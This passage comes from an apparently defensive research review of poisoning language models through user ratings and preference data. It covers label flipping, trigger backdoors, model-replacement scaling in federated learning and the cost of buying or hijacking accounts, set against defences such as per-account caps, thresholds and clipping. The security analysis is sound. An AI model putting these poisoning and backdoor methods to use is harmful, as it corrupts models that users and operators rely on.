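*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap. In its experiment, 10% of the DPO pairs favoured an answer that was negative about AI. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs on which the model preferred the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. But the models wrote such answers to new prompts much less often. This is probably because DPO trains on the difference in likelihood between two answers, which can grow when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred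 one remains uncommon.

*LLM Hypnosis* covers only two invented animals, four false news stories and one coding flaw, and both poisoned models have about 7 billion parameters. Each training run took less than an hour on a single H100 GPU. Larger models may learn more from each record, or their existing knowledge may be harder to change. The attack's repetitive prompts might also be easy for a service to filter out, but the paper doesn't test this.

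### Why honest feedback may not cancel the poison

Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that 10,000 clean records did so little to undo the poison because the poisoned records all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones push it in directions that have almost nothing to do with the attacker's target.

Suppose each of 100 poisoned records pushes the model one unit towards a false claim, for a total of 100. Each of 10,000 clean records is about something else and pushes the model 0.01 units towards or away from the claim at random. These pushes mostly cancel each other and typically add up to about 1. But if every clean record pushed 0.01 units away from the claim, they would add up to 100 and cancel the poison. Honest users can therefore counter the attack even if each opposes it only weakly, provided that enough of them do.

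The team didn't measure these directions, so this is still a hypothesis. Their clean data also favoured the attacker, because a general collection of questions and answers presumably contains nothing about wags. The hypothesis predicts that adding honest feedback would help on popular subjects, where honest ratings would compete with the attacker's, and that obscure subjects would be the easiest to poison.

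A theoretical result supports this reading. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt) an attacker has to add to an existing dataset. In their simplest case, the reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. The following number of identical poisoned pairs is then enough, rounded up:

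M = |ω · g| / 0.278.

Here ω is the weights that the attacker wants the reward model to learn, and g is the gradient of the training loss on the honest data at those weights. Roughly, g measures how strongly the honest data moves the model away from the attacker's target. Adding honest records leaves M the same if they have no bearing on the change the attacker wants, but M grows in proportion to the dataset if a fixed share of them counteracts that change.

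The formula assumes that the attacker can find a pair of answers with exactly the right features, which is difficult for someone who can't write the answers. The number it gives is enough for the attack to succeed, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. The same is true of the paper's general upper bounds, which grow in proportion to the amount of honest data. The lower bound for DPO, which no attacker can beat, shrinks as honest data is added and eventually becomes uninformative. The theorems therefore don't prove that a larger dataset is safer.

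### Attacks that change existing labels

Other researchers have studied attackers who flip labels in an existing dataset, so that the worse answer counts as the better one. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show that in a simplified version of DPO, each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, of length at most 2β, where β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. To steer training to a target model, the flips must cancel the gradient that the original data produces at that target. If that gradient has length G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

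With β = 0.1 and G = 20, for example, the attack needs at least 100 flips, and 100 are enough only if they all push in the same direction. If they push in unrelated directions, their combined length is at most 2, which is too short for the attack to work. Yang and colleagues recovered attacks of seven and ten flips in experiments on real preference data, but they had built the targets from those same flips. Their results show that the search methods work, but not that ten flips are enough to reach a target of the attacker's choice.

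Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that an attacker needs to flip few labels when a dataset contains many similar records. They tried to make a reward model rank a target answer above the others. In a safety dataset of 30,000 comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, achieved this every time. The dataset contained many near-identical answers, so the attacker could flip the labels of those closest to the target. A chatbot trained with a reward model poisoned by flipping 1% of the labels chose the target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. However, they ran the language-model experiment only once, and their attacker could search the whole dataset for the best labels to flip, which someone rating their own conversations can't do.

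Other targets took thousands of labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues started with an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. Different sets of flips can produce the same reward model, so they searched for the smallest set that would produce the same model as the original attack. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, this reduced the number of flips by 8–13%, from about 3,700 to between 3,200 and 3,400. On a dataset of about 161,000, it reduced the number by 20–30%, which still left at least 5,600 flips. On a dataset of 3,820, it saved nothing because the data contained too little redundancy.

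These figures don't prove that the attack requires thousands of flips. The search looks for a way to copy one particular poisoned reward model with fewer flips, but a different reward model that needs fewer still might also lengthen answers. The attacks with fewer flips were also sometimes weaker. For one model, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%.

### Reinforcement learning raises the cost

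Poisoning a reward model is easier than poisoning the chatbot trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator with much the same powers as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*. The annotator writes harmful prompts containing a trigger word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, lowered the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42%.

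The chatbot itself was much harder to change. The team trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs (about 2,100) were poisoned. A narrower backdoor, limited to prompts about murder, worked at 3%. During PPO the attacker no longer chooses which answers get rewarded, and if the chatbot rarely writes harmful answers, the poisoned reward model has few to reward.

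Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. With 3% poison, the attack failed after one pass of PPO through the data and worked after two, but the backdoor was weaker than with 5% poison and one pass. This appears to conflict with the results of Hillel and colleagues. However, repeating prompts isn't the same as adding new ones, and all the experiments used a single dataset.

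The more recent *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a large difference between training methods. It used the same type of data and a trigger phrase meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Under DPO, the attack had a 93% success rate when 1.5% of the preference pairs were poisoned, and 100% when 2% were. Under PPO, even poisoning 5% had almost no effect. DPO's weak results in *LLM Hypnosis* therefore don't mean that it resists poisoning in general.

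Poison from an earlier stage of training made both attacks easier. Sanderson and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on written answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they poisoned 0.5% of these refusals, about 23 examples, the attack on DPO reached 100% with only 1% of the preference pairs poisoned. The PPO attack worked in the larger models they tested only when they combined the two kinds of poison. It still failed on the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. A service that trains on users' conversations and ratings would therefore underestimate an account's influence if it counted only the ratings.

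### What providers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI say they may train on conversations that users have rated, and Meta has published results from training on its users' reactions. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users as evidence that companies update their models with such feedback. None of this shows that an outsider has used ratings to plant a claim in a commercial chatbot.

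These documents mostly cover what companies collect and how they use it. They don't reliably show what happens when one account rates hundreds of answers, because a company may limit heavy raters without announcing it. Meta's paper on its Instagram characters, for example, lists no per-user cap, but Meta may have other controls. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and say they have contacted the major providers about the attack.

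The researchers did not test a per-account limit. They counted all 200 poisoned records in full, as if one user could submit them all. With a cap of ten records per account, an attacker would need twenty accounts to submit the same number.

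## Capping the number of records each account contributes

To enforce a cap of b records per account, a service groups its feedback by account and keeps b records, chosen at random, from every account that has more. If each record belongs to only one account, the service can cap each account separately. Privacy engineers regard this as a routine preparation step, but it matters more to an attacker, who needs one account for every b poisoned records.

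### Enforcing a cap on a very large dataset

The random choice is meant to avoid bias, but it also limits poisoning. Suppose an attacker sends 50 ordinary ratings along with 50 poisoned ones to make an account look normal. With b = 10, a random choice lets about five poisoned records through. If the service kept the first ten records it received, the attacker could send the poisoned ones first and get ten through.

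In a large dataset, one user's records are spread over many machines. *Plume* (Amin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google caps each user's records in a system that routinely processes trillions of them. The system puts each user's items in a random order using a hash function (a calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number). Each machine keeps the user's first L items among the records it holds, where L is the cap. The machines then merge their lists and keep only the first L again. Because every machine uses the same order for a given user, the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the records.

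In Plume, L limits how many different "keys" (the items being counted, such as words or search queries) each user can contribute to. A separate cap limits how much a user can add to any one key. In a test on 3.8 million Reddit posts, each user could contribute to at most 512 words and count at most eight times towards each. Plume can also handle large datasets. On synthetic data with up to a billion users, it took at most four times as long as an ordinary count.

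Some records belong to several people, such as a shared document or a photograph of friends. Keeping such a record counts toward the cap of each owner. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that selects records in rounds. In each round, every user below the cap proposes as many records as they can still contribute, and the algorithm accepts a record only if all its owners propose it. It then drops the remaining records of anyone who has reached the cap.

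Suppose the cap is one record per account and there are three records. Ana and Ben own the first, Ben and Carla own the second, and Carla alone owns the third. Everyone prefers them in that order. Ana and Ben both propose the first record, so the program keeps it. Carla proposes the second, but Ben doesn't. Ben has reached the cap with the first record, so the program drops the second and keeps Carla's third in the next round. An attacker gains nothing by sharing records between accounts, because each shared record counts against all of its owners.

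Plume works in batches, so it can sort the data by user before it discards anything. A service that processes ratings as they arrive has to remember which accounts have reached the cap. Epasto, Lyu and Manurangsi (2026), in *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory*, note that remembering k such accounts takes at least on the order of k bits. They also prove that the memory problem is unavoidable for some tasks, such as keeping a running count of active users with user-level privacy. To reach a certain accuracy, any private method for this task needs memory that grows roughly with the cube root of the number of updates, whereas a non-private approximate count needs almost none.

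Counting the feedback records from each account takes little storage. One byte can count up to 255 records, so a service with a billion accounts would need about a gigabyte.

### Choosing b

A low cap discards useful data, while a high one lets a few accounts have a large influence. Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*, study this trade-off for a private histogram with d counts, such as the number of upvotes in each of d subjects, and privacy parameter ε. The noise must be large enough to hide the largest contribution the cap allows, so lowering the cap by one reduces the total noise by d/ε on average. It also removes one more record from every user above the cap. These effects balance when about d/ε users are above the cap. Liu and colleagues show that a cap equal to the ⌈d/ε⌉-th largest per-user record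 count gives at most twice the error of the best possible cap.

A service with 200,000 accounts might hold one million records, with 190,000 accounts having sent two each and 10,000 having sent 62 each. With 100 subjects and ε = 1, this rule sets the cap at the record count of the 100th heaviest account, which is 62, so the cap would remove nothing. Ponomareva and colleagues mention another rule, which sets b at the median number of records per user. The median here is two, and that cap would discard 600,000 records. Two reasonable rules therefore give caps of 62 and 2 for the same data, and neither depends on how many accounts an attacker can obtain.

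Very low caps can badly damage a dataset. Using synthetic data for ten million users, Amin and colleagues found that limiting each user to one key, instead of a well-chosen number of keys, multiplied the absolute error by about 2.4 and the relative error by about 19. These are errors in counts, and the effect on a language model could be larger or smaller.

A service can also limit heavy users' influence without discarding any of their records. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) derives the rule with the smallest worst-case error for a private average when users contribute unequal amounts. The rule moves a heavy user's values towards the middle of the range until their combined influence falls to a limit T. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and T is 10, it moves each rating from an account with 300 of them into the range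 from 0.483 to 0.517, so together they can change the total by at most 10. The rule depends only on how many records each user has, not on their contents.

In training, a service could similarly give each of the account's 300 records a thirtieth of the normal weight, instead of keeping ten at full weight. This would preserve more variety in honest users' feedback, but it might be a weaker defence. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, the number of poisoned samples an attack needed rose by a much smaller factor than the cut. If reducing weights works the same way, 300 records at reduced weight would help an attacker more than ten at full weight.

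### How many accounts an attack needs

Suppose an attack works once M poisoned records reach training. With a cap of b, k accounts can supply at most kb records, so the attacker needs kb to be at least M. The smallest number of accounts that achieves this is

k = ⌈M/b⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If each account costs p, the accounts cost ⌈M/b⌉ × p in total.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, use the same formula for attacks on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. They add the cost of each vote and of software that identifies which chatbot wrote an anonymous answer. Someone poisoning feedback doesn't need that software but has to produce the conversations and ratings.

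The formula treats M as fixed, so it doesn't include the amount of honest data. The fine-tuning experiments largely support this assumption for backdoors. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) had already reported that the same amount of poison worked about as well against code-suggestion models when the fine-tuning dataset was twice as large. If M grows with the dataset, as it may when an attack targets a popular subject without using a trigger, the number of accounts needed grows too.

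The price of an account depends on what the service requires at sign-up. Many services send a code to a phone number, and some vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that one such verification cost an average of $0.26 in the US in the year to July 2025. The table applies this price to the service with one million records, for attacks of 50, 250 and 1,000 records. Simple backdoors in fine-tuning needed about 50 records, the main upvote attack used 200, and the hidden tool call needed about 1,000.

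| Cap per account | Honest records kept | Accounts and cost for M = 50 | Accounts and cost for M = 250 | Accounts and cost for M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 630,000 | 2 ($0.52) | 10 ($2.60) | 40 ($10.40) |
| 5 | 430,000 | 10 ($2.60) | 50 ($13) | 200 ($52) |
| 1 | 200,000 | 50 ($13) | 250 ($65) | 1,000 ($260) |

The cap is a poor trade for the service. For M = 250, tightening it from 25 to 1 discards another 430,000 honest records and costs the attacker another $62.40. An attacker who buys enough accounts also keeps all 250 poisoned records, and their share of the data rises from 0.025% with no cap to 0.125% with a cap of one, because the service has discarded 800,000 honest records.

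A cap works much better against someone with only one account. With b = 5, that person can supply at most five records, fewer than the smallest budget in the fine-tuning experiments, about 15. The cap also limits the accidental influence of a customer who upvotes everything, and it forces a serious attacker to run a group of accounts, which the service can look for.

If a service trains on only a random tenth of its ratings, capping each account's ratings before sampling is a better defence than capping them afterwards. With a cap of 25 applied first, each account supplies about 2.5 records, so an attacker with M = 250 needs about 100 accounts. If the service samples first, an account can send 250 ratings and fill its quota with the 25 or so that survive, so roughly ten accounts are enough. However, capping first also discards records from heavy users that sampling alone might have kept.

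### What an account really costs

The Cambridge prices come from an index that tracks verifications for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the index. A verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. At these prices, 250 accounts would cost between $20 and about $1,230. An attacker will usually choose the cheapest country the service accepts, so high prices in Japan protect a service only if it treats accounts from elsewhere differently.

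A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the attacker has to pay for failures too, a 21% success rate raises the price of a working account from $0.26 to about $1.24. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of phone number, since platforms can block virtual numbers more easily than physical SIM cards.

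Multiplying accounts by price can also overstate the cost. In *Identity Amortization* (2026), Maleki, Sainz and colleagues study what happens when one phone number can verify several accounts. If a number costs K, supports m accounts, and each account has a further cost c of its own, then g accounts cost

K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc

instead of g(K + c). Suppose a number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and each account costs another $0.10. Fifty accounts then cost $15, although a service that expected one number per account would estimate $55. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. A service can correct this by limiting how many accounts may use the same number, which doesn't affect honest people with one account. The correction doesn't simply carry over to the Cambridge figures, because vendors already spread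 the cost of a SIM card over many platforms when they set their prices.

Stricter checks cost more to pass. X's Community Notes, which lets users write and rate notes on misleading posts, accepts ratings only from accounts with a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an account costs about $3 a month, based on cheap prepaid plans. At that price, 250 accounts cost $750 a month and ten cost $30. Stricter checks would also exclude some honest users, and the loss of their good feedback might outweigh the gain in security.

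### Resetting caps and reusing accounts

The formula assumes that each account can use its quota only once. If a service resets the cap every training cycle, an account that takes part in R cycles can supply Rb records, and the attacker needs only ⌈M/(Rb)⌉ accounts. With a cap of five, monthly training and M = 250, an attacker who contributes every month for a year needs five accounts instead of 50.

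That saving depends on the poison building up from month to month. It does build up if the service adds each month's feedback to a growing dataset. If each cycle starts from a clean model and uses only the latest feedback, the earlier poison disappears and the reset does no harm. If the service keeps training the same model but drops the old data, the poison may build up, but this is harder to predict because later clean training weakened backdoors at very different rates in the experiments.

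Some private training systems make users wait before they can take part again. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an algorithm for training language models on people's phones in which each round excludes anyone who took part in any of a set number of preceding rounds. If a feedback service trained monthly and made each account sit out three rounds after taking part, the account could take part three times a year. With a cap of five records per round, it could supply 15 a year, so an attacker with M = 250 would need 17 accounts, which is better than five but still far from 50.

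An attacker can also use the same accounts for several targets. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push some low-quality notes over the publication threshold in the core scoring algorithm of Community Notes. They estimated that attacking one note costs $30.50, of which $30 pays for ten accounts. Using those accounts on ten notes in the same month lowers the cost to about $3.50 per note.

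However, reusing accounts makes them easier to find. X looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the 0.1% most active raters to see whether a note still qualifies. A feedback service could apply the same checks to accounts that keep upvoting similar answers. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving accounts idle between attacks or opening new ones, but this would raise the cost towards that of using each account only once.

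### Hijacked and second-hand accounts

Some attackers will buy accounts instead of registering them. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) warns that an attacker can buy accounts that are years old and have believable histories, which defeats checks on an account's age. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings for social media accounts on one marketplace, with a total asking price of $366.7 million. Those prices depend on things like an account's audience and subject, which don't matter for rating a chatbot's answers, so they are a poor guide to what an old chatbot account would cost.

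A hijacked account's usefulness to an attacker depends on which records the service keeps. Suppose the service with one million records sets a cap of five and keeps the earliest five from each account. An attacker gains nothing by taking over heavy users' accounts, because they have already reached the cap. The 190,000 light users can each contribute three more records, so an attacker would have to take over 84 of their accounts to insert M = 250 poisoned records. If the service instead chooses five records at random, an attacker can use any account by submitting enough poisoned records to outnumber the honest ones. For example, if an attacker adds 620 poisoned ratings to a heavy user's 62 honest ones, an average of about 4.5 of the five records kept will be poisoned.

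Keeping the earliest records protects established accounts, while choosing records at random works better against new accounts that mix poisoned ratings with ordinary ones. To get both benefits, a service could choose at random and make the choice permanent at the end of each period.

Other defences work before the ratings arrive. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, experts say it can sharply reduce unauthorised access, though it causes some inconvenience. It doesn't help when the owner sells the account, but a sudden change in behaviour may still be visible. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* gives the example of an account used for a quiet hobby for six years and then for coordinated political messages for six weeks,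 although the paper doesn't test a detector for this.

### The loss of expert users

Caps remove the most records from the people who give the most feedback. In the example, the 10,000 heavy accounts supply 62% of the records. A cap of 25 reduces their share to about 40%, a cap of five to about 12%, and a cap of one to 5%. Some of these users may be professionals who test the chatbot on difficult work all day, and Ponomareva and colleagues note that people with more data may also have better data. A cap could therefore lower the average quality of the feedback as well as the amount.

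A service could give trusted users a higher cap. The algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues allows a different limit for each user. But a higher cap makes a trusted account more valuable to steal. If trusted users may contribute 50 records each, five hijacked accounts are enough to reach M = 250.

Another approach, suggested by X's treatment of its most active raters, is to use heavy users' data but check how much the results depend on it. A service could train a small reward model with and without these users' data and examine the answers whose scores change most. This would expose a few very busy accounts, but not 250 accounts that send one record each.

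### Lifetime caps and caps per topic

The obvious fix for resetting caps is to never reset them. Epasto and colleagues describe private counting methods that ignore all further updates from a user who has reached the limit. If the service applies this rule for the life of an account, an attacker again needs ⌈M/b⌉ accounts, no matter how long they wait. But the service has to store a count, or a code that links an account's records, for as long as the cap lasts, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of separating feedback from user IDs. Long-standing customers also eventually lose their influence, even when the product has changed and their old ratings are out of date.

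A cap per topic loses less data. Plume's two limits are a useful model because they restrict both the number of keys and the contribution to each key. Suppose a service accepts records on up to 25 topics from each account but only one record per topic. If the heavy users' 62 records cover at least 25 topics, and the light users' two records are on different topics, the service still keeps 630,000 honest records, as many as with an overall cap of 25. An attacker who wants to plant 250 recommendations for one brand of painkiller needs 250 accounts, the same number as with an overall cap of one, instead of the ten needed with an overall cap of 25.

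Capping records by topic works only if the poisoned records have to stay on one topic, as they do when they spread a false claim about a product. A backdoor may not have this limit. An attacker who wants the model to answer in German after an odd phrase can attach that phrase to questions about cooking, tax and football, and each question counts towards a different topic's quota. The service also has to sort records into topics reliably, and attackers will look for wording that gets their records sorted into the wrong topic.

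### Requiring a minimum number of accounts

Private counting systems also publish a key only if enough different users contributed to it, a rule that applies more directly to rare phrases. Amin and colleagues give the example of a recipe search for "kasagna", a misspelling of lasagna. If only one person typed it, publishing even its count would reveal that this person's data was in the dataset. Plume therefore counts the distinct users behind each key and decides whether to release the key with a randomised test, such as adding noise to the count and comparing the result with a threshold.

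A feedback service could likewise refuse to train on a phrase, claim or recommendation until at least t accounts have contributed records containing it. The attacker then needs ⌈M/b⌉ or t accounts, whichever is larger. With M = 250, a cap of b = 25 and t = 100, the number of accounts rises from 10 to 100, and the cost at the US price from $2.60 to $26. The service doesn't need to add noise for this purpose, though it may want to keep t secret.

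If the service notices the right pattern, the rule would mainly catch rare triggers, because only the attacker's accounts contain them. A common trigger, such as the 2026 date in the hidden tool call experiment, would pass easily because honest records contain it too. The rule also removes rare but legitimate material, including questions about uncommon diseases or little-used programming languages, where good feedback may be especially scarce.

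Capping each user's records before applying a popularity threshold wastes honest data. Amin and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps one location per user, where every user visits their own home and one popular landmark. If the system chooses at random, it keeps the home about half the time. The homes then fail the threshold because only one person visits each, and the landmark's count comes out at about half its true value. Plume avoids this by capping once to find the popular keys, then returning to the original data and capping again among only those keys. On the Reddit data, a version that capped only once had about 38% more relative error. A feedback service could make the same second pass so that records it later rejects don't use up honest users' quotas.

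Small thresholds add little protection. Community Notes requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of its main divide in opinion, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that this adds only a few ratings to the number an attacker needs. A threshold is also weak if an attacker can easily get many accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), which studies votes in online organisations run with crypto tokens, proposes requiring a minimum number of people who have each proved that they are a unique person. That would be far stronger than requiring a minimum number of phone numbers, but it is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to click thumbs-up.

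A service can also choose whom to ask for ratings. Selvam and colleagues helped X deploy a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. They calculate that if each account had a 1% chance of being asked, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, or about 1,000 instead of ten for M = 250 and a cap of 25. A chatbot service using this defence would have to ignore unsolicited ratings, or at least check them against the solicited ones, and would collect usable feedback more slowly.

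### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a per-account count cap stops a fixed-count poisoning attack on a language model. The closest work is by Huang and colleagues, who used past votes from Chatbot Arena to simulate attacks that moved chatbots up or down the ranking, often with fewer than a thousand votes. They recommended limiting each account's actions, perhaps to the median number for honest users, but concluded that it would be almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who hires real people to vote. Their findings may not apply to language models, which can generalise from the records they receive, whereas the leaderboard only adds up votes.

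Researchers could test caps directly and fairly simply by assigning the poisoned records from an existing experiment to different numbers of accounts, applying several caps, and training a model on the records that remain. The published results already allow a rough prediction, because ordinary training takes no account of who sent a record. Three accounts with a cap of ten records each would deliver 30 poisoned samples. According to the fitted formula, that is about enough for 80% success with the Llama backdoor, but well short of the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5-turbo needed for its language switch. It is harder to predict how the attack would fare once the same cap had also removed most of the heavy users' honest feedback.

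## Clipping each participant's update in federated learning

Researchers have tested attacks on clipping far more often than attacks on count caps, mostly in federated learning, which trains one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Phone keyboards that predict the next word are a common example. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected devices. Each device trains its copy on the owner's data and sends back an update, the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and adds the average to its model.

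Each device, or participant, corresponds to an account at a feedback service, but it does its own training and can send the server any numbers, whereas a chatbot company computes the effect of a user's ratings itself. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, so the server can't inspect what each participant sent.

### Multiplying an update to overwrite the model

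Suppose 100 participants take part in a round, and an attacker has trained a backdoored copy that lies at a distance of 3 from the server's model. If the attacker sends that change unscaled, averaging divides it by 100 and the server's model moves by only 0.03. The attacker therefore multiplies the update by 100, giving it a length of 300. After averaging, the server's model has moved by 3 and is almost identical to the attacker's. Honest updates have little effect on this result late in training, because by then they mostly cancel out.

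Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced this attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and called it model replacement. They tested it on a word predictor trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. One attacker taking part in one round could raise a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Poisoning the training data without multiplying the update did not work in a single round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker using model replacement had to control eight participants to reach 50% success on average. An attacker using only poisoned data had to control far more, but the paper gives two different figures, 400 participants and 2.5% of all participants (about 2,000).

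Clipping blocks the multiplication. The server replaces each update u with

u′ = u × min(1, C / ‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the update's length and C is the greatest length the server allows. With C = 2, the attacker's update of length 300 shrinks to 2 and moves the averaged model by 0.02. The attacker would have to take part 150 times to cover the distance of 3, even if honest participants undid none of the progress.

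The server also has to give every participant the same weight. Many systems give more weight to participants with more data, and Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME* that an attacker can exploit this by lying about the size of its dataset. A feedback service counts the records itself, so an account can't lie about how many it has. But if the service clipped each account's gradient and then weighted accounts by their number of ratings, an account with 300 upvotes would regain the extra influence that clipping had removed.

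### Two early tests with different results

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried their attack against clipping combined with noise, in a single round with 1,000 participants. The attackers knew the limit, because the server sends it to every participant, and scaled their updates to stay within it. The backdoor still worked when at least 50 of the participants (5%) were attackers. Tighter limits and more noise stopped it but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary words.

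Five of the ten backdoor sentences tested needed updates longer than a clipping limit of 15. To teach the model "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the attacker needed an update of length 53. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" cut this to 27, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89. Clipping is therefore weakest when the trigger is unusual and the response is common, a combination that suits attackers.

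Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported more encouraging results in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from 3,383 users, with 30 users in each round. One participant in every round (3.3%) was an attacker trying to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so limiting the length to 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That limit stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, although adding a small amount of noise helped.

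Attacks also weakened when fewer than 1% of participants were attackers. At 0.33%, one attacker appeared every ten rounds. Sun and colleagues concluded that a reasonably successful attack needs many attackers, but they cautioned that this might not hold for a better attacker. Theirs trained a slightly altered model and scaled up the change to the size limit. A better one might design the most harmful update of the permitted size, or plan over several rounds.

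### Attacks that stay within the limit

Clipping has no effect on an attacker whose updates stay within the limit. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) shows this in a system that detects intrusions into company networks, where a backdoor made malicious traffic pass as normal. When the attacker tripled the size of its update, the backdoor succeeded about 90% of the time under a loose limit, and tighter clipping reduced this to 5%. When the attacker did not enlarge the update, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time despite clipping.

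Experiments in *RoFL* (2021), a paper on defences, also suggest that clipping can leave an attacker who manipulates updates doing little better than someone who follows the rules and trains on poisoned data. This is useful in federated learning, but much less so for a feedback service, whose users can only supply poisoned data anyway.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded to Sun and colleagues with attacks on inputs that honest participants rarely have. One attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. During training, the attacker repeatedly moved its copy of the model back towards the server's model, so that its final update was already within the permitted limit. Across their tasks, the backdoors could succeed when 0.5–1% of participants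 were attackers.

Wang and colleagues' simplest attack is closer to what a chatbot user can do. The attacker trained normally on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary data, took part in one round out of ten, and still got past clipping. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker inserted part of the backdoor in each of those rounds. Taking part less often slowed the attack, but it still succeeded if training went on long enough.

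Later attacks needed fewer participants. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled one participant out of 100. The server picked ten per round for 50 rounds, so it would pick the attacker about five times. The trigger was a small patch of pixels, which the attacker adjusted until it worked on several simulated versions of the model. The attack succeeded on every test image with a clipping limit of 1.0, and on 91% with a limit of 0.1.

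These figures overstate the effect of the poisoning. When Qin and colleagues tried one of their patches on an unpoisoned model, it still worked 50% of the time, so it was partly exploiting a weakness the image classifier already had. To design the patch, the attacker also needs a copy of the current model, which federated learning provides and a commercial chatbot usually doesn't.

### How clipping is used now

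In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several defences against a deliberately powerful attacker who sees every honest update before sending its own. To get past clipping, the attacker only had to scale its update to the maximum permitted length. One attacker among 20 participants succeeded 90% of the time, compared with more than 99% with no defence. The researchers report that the attack worked at any limit loose enough to leave the model useful.

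Adding small amounts of noise to clipped updates doesn't reliably stop backdoors. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested clipping and noise together against four attackers among 100 participants. With ten participants per round for 200 rounds, the attackers would send about 80 poisoned updates in total. The backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time on handwritten digits, but 66% of the time on pictures of clothing and 71% on small colour photographs. Sun and colleagues also used handwritten digits, so their good result may be partly due to the task.

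Researchers therefore tend to treat clipping as one part of a larger defence. FLAME first groups updates by direction and discards the outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise. Fenaux and colleagues got a backdoor past it with two attackers out of 20, though the backdoor worked only 56% of the time. They recommend filtering out unusual updates, which catches strong attacks, and training briefly on trusted data after each round, which removes weak ones. The three best versions of this combination used 2,000 trusted images, or 4% of the data, and withstood every attack the researchers tried.

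This might be easier for a feedback service than for a federated server, because the service can read all the records and pay trusted people to rate answers. However, Fenaux and colleagues tested image classifiers, and in language models, later training on clean data removed backdoors at very uneven rates.

### Does the share of attackers matter, or their number?

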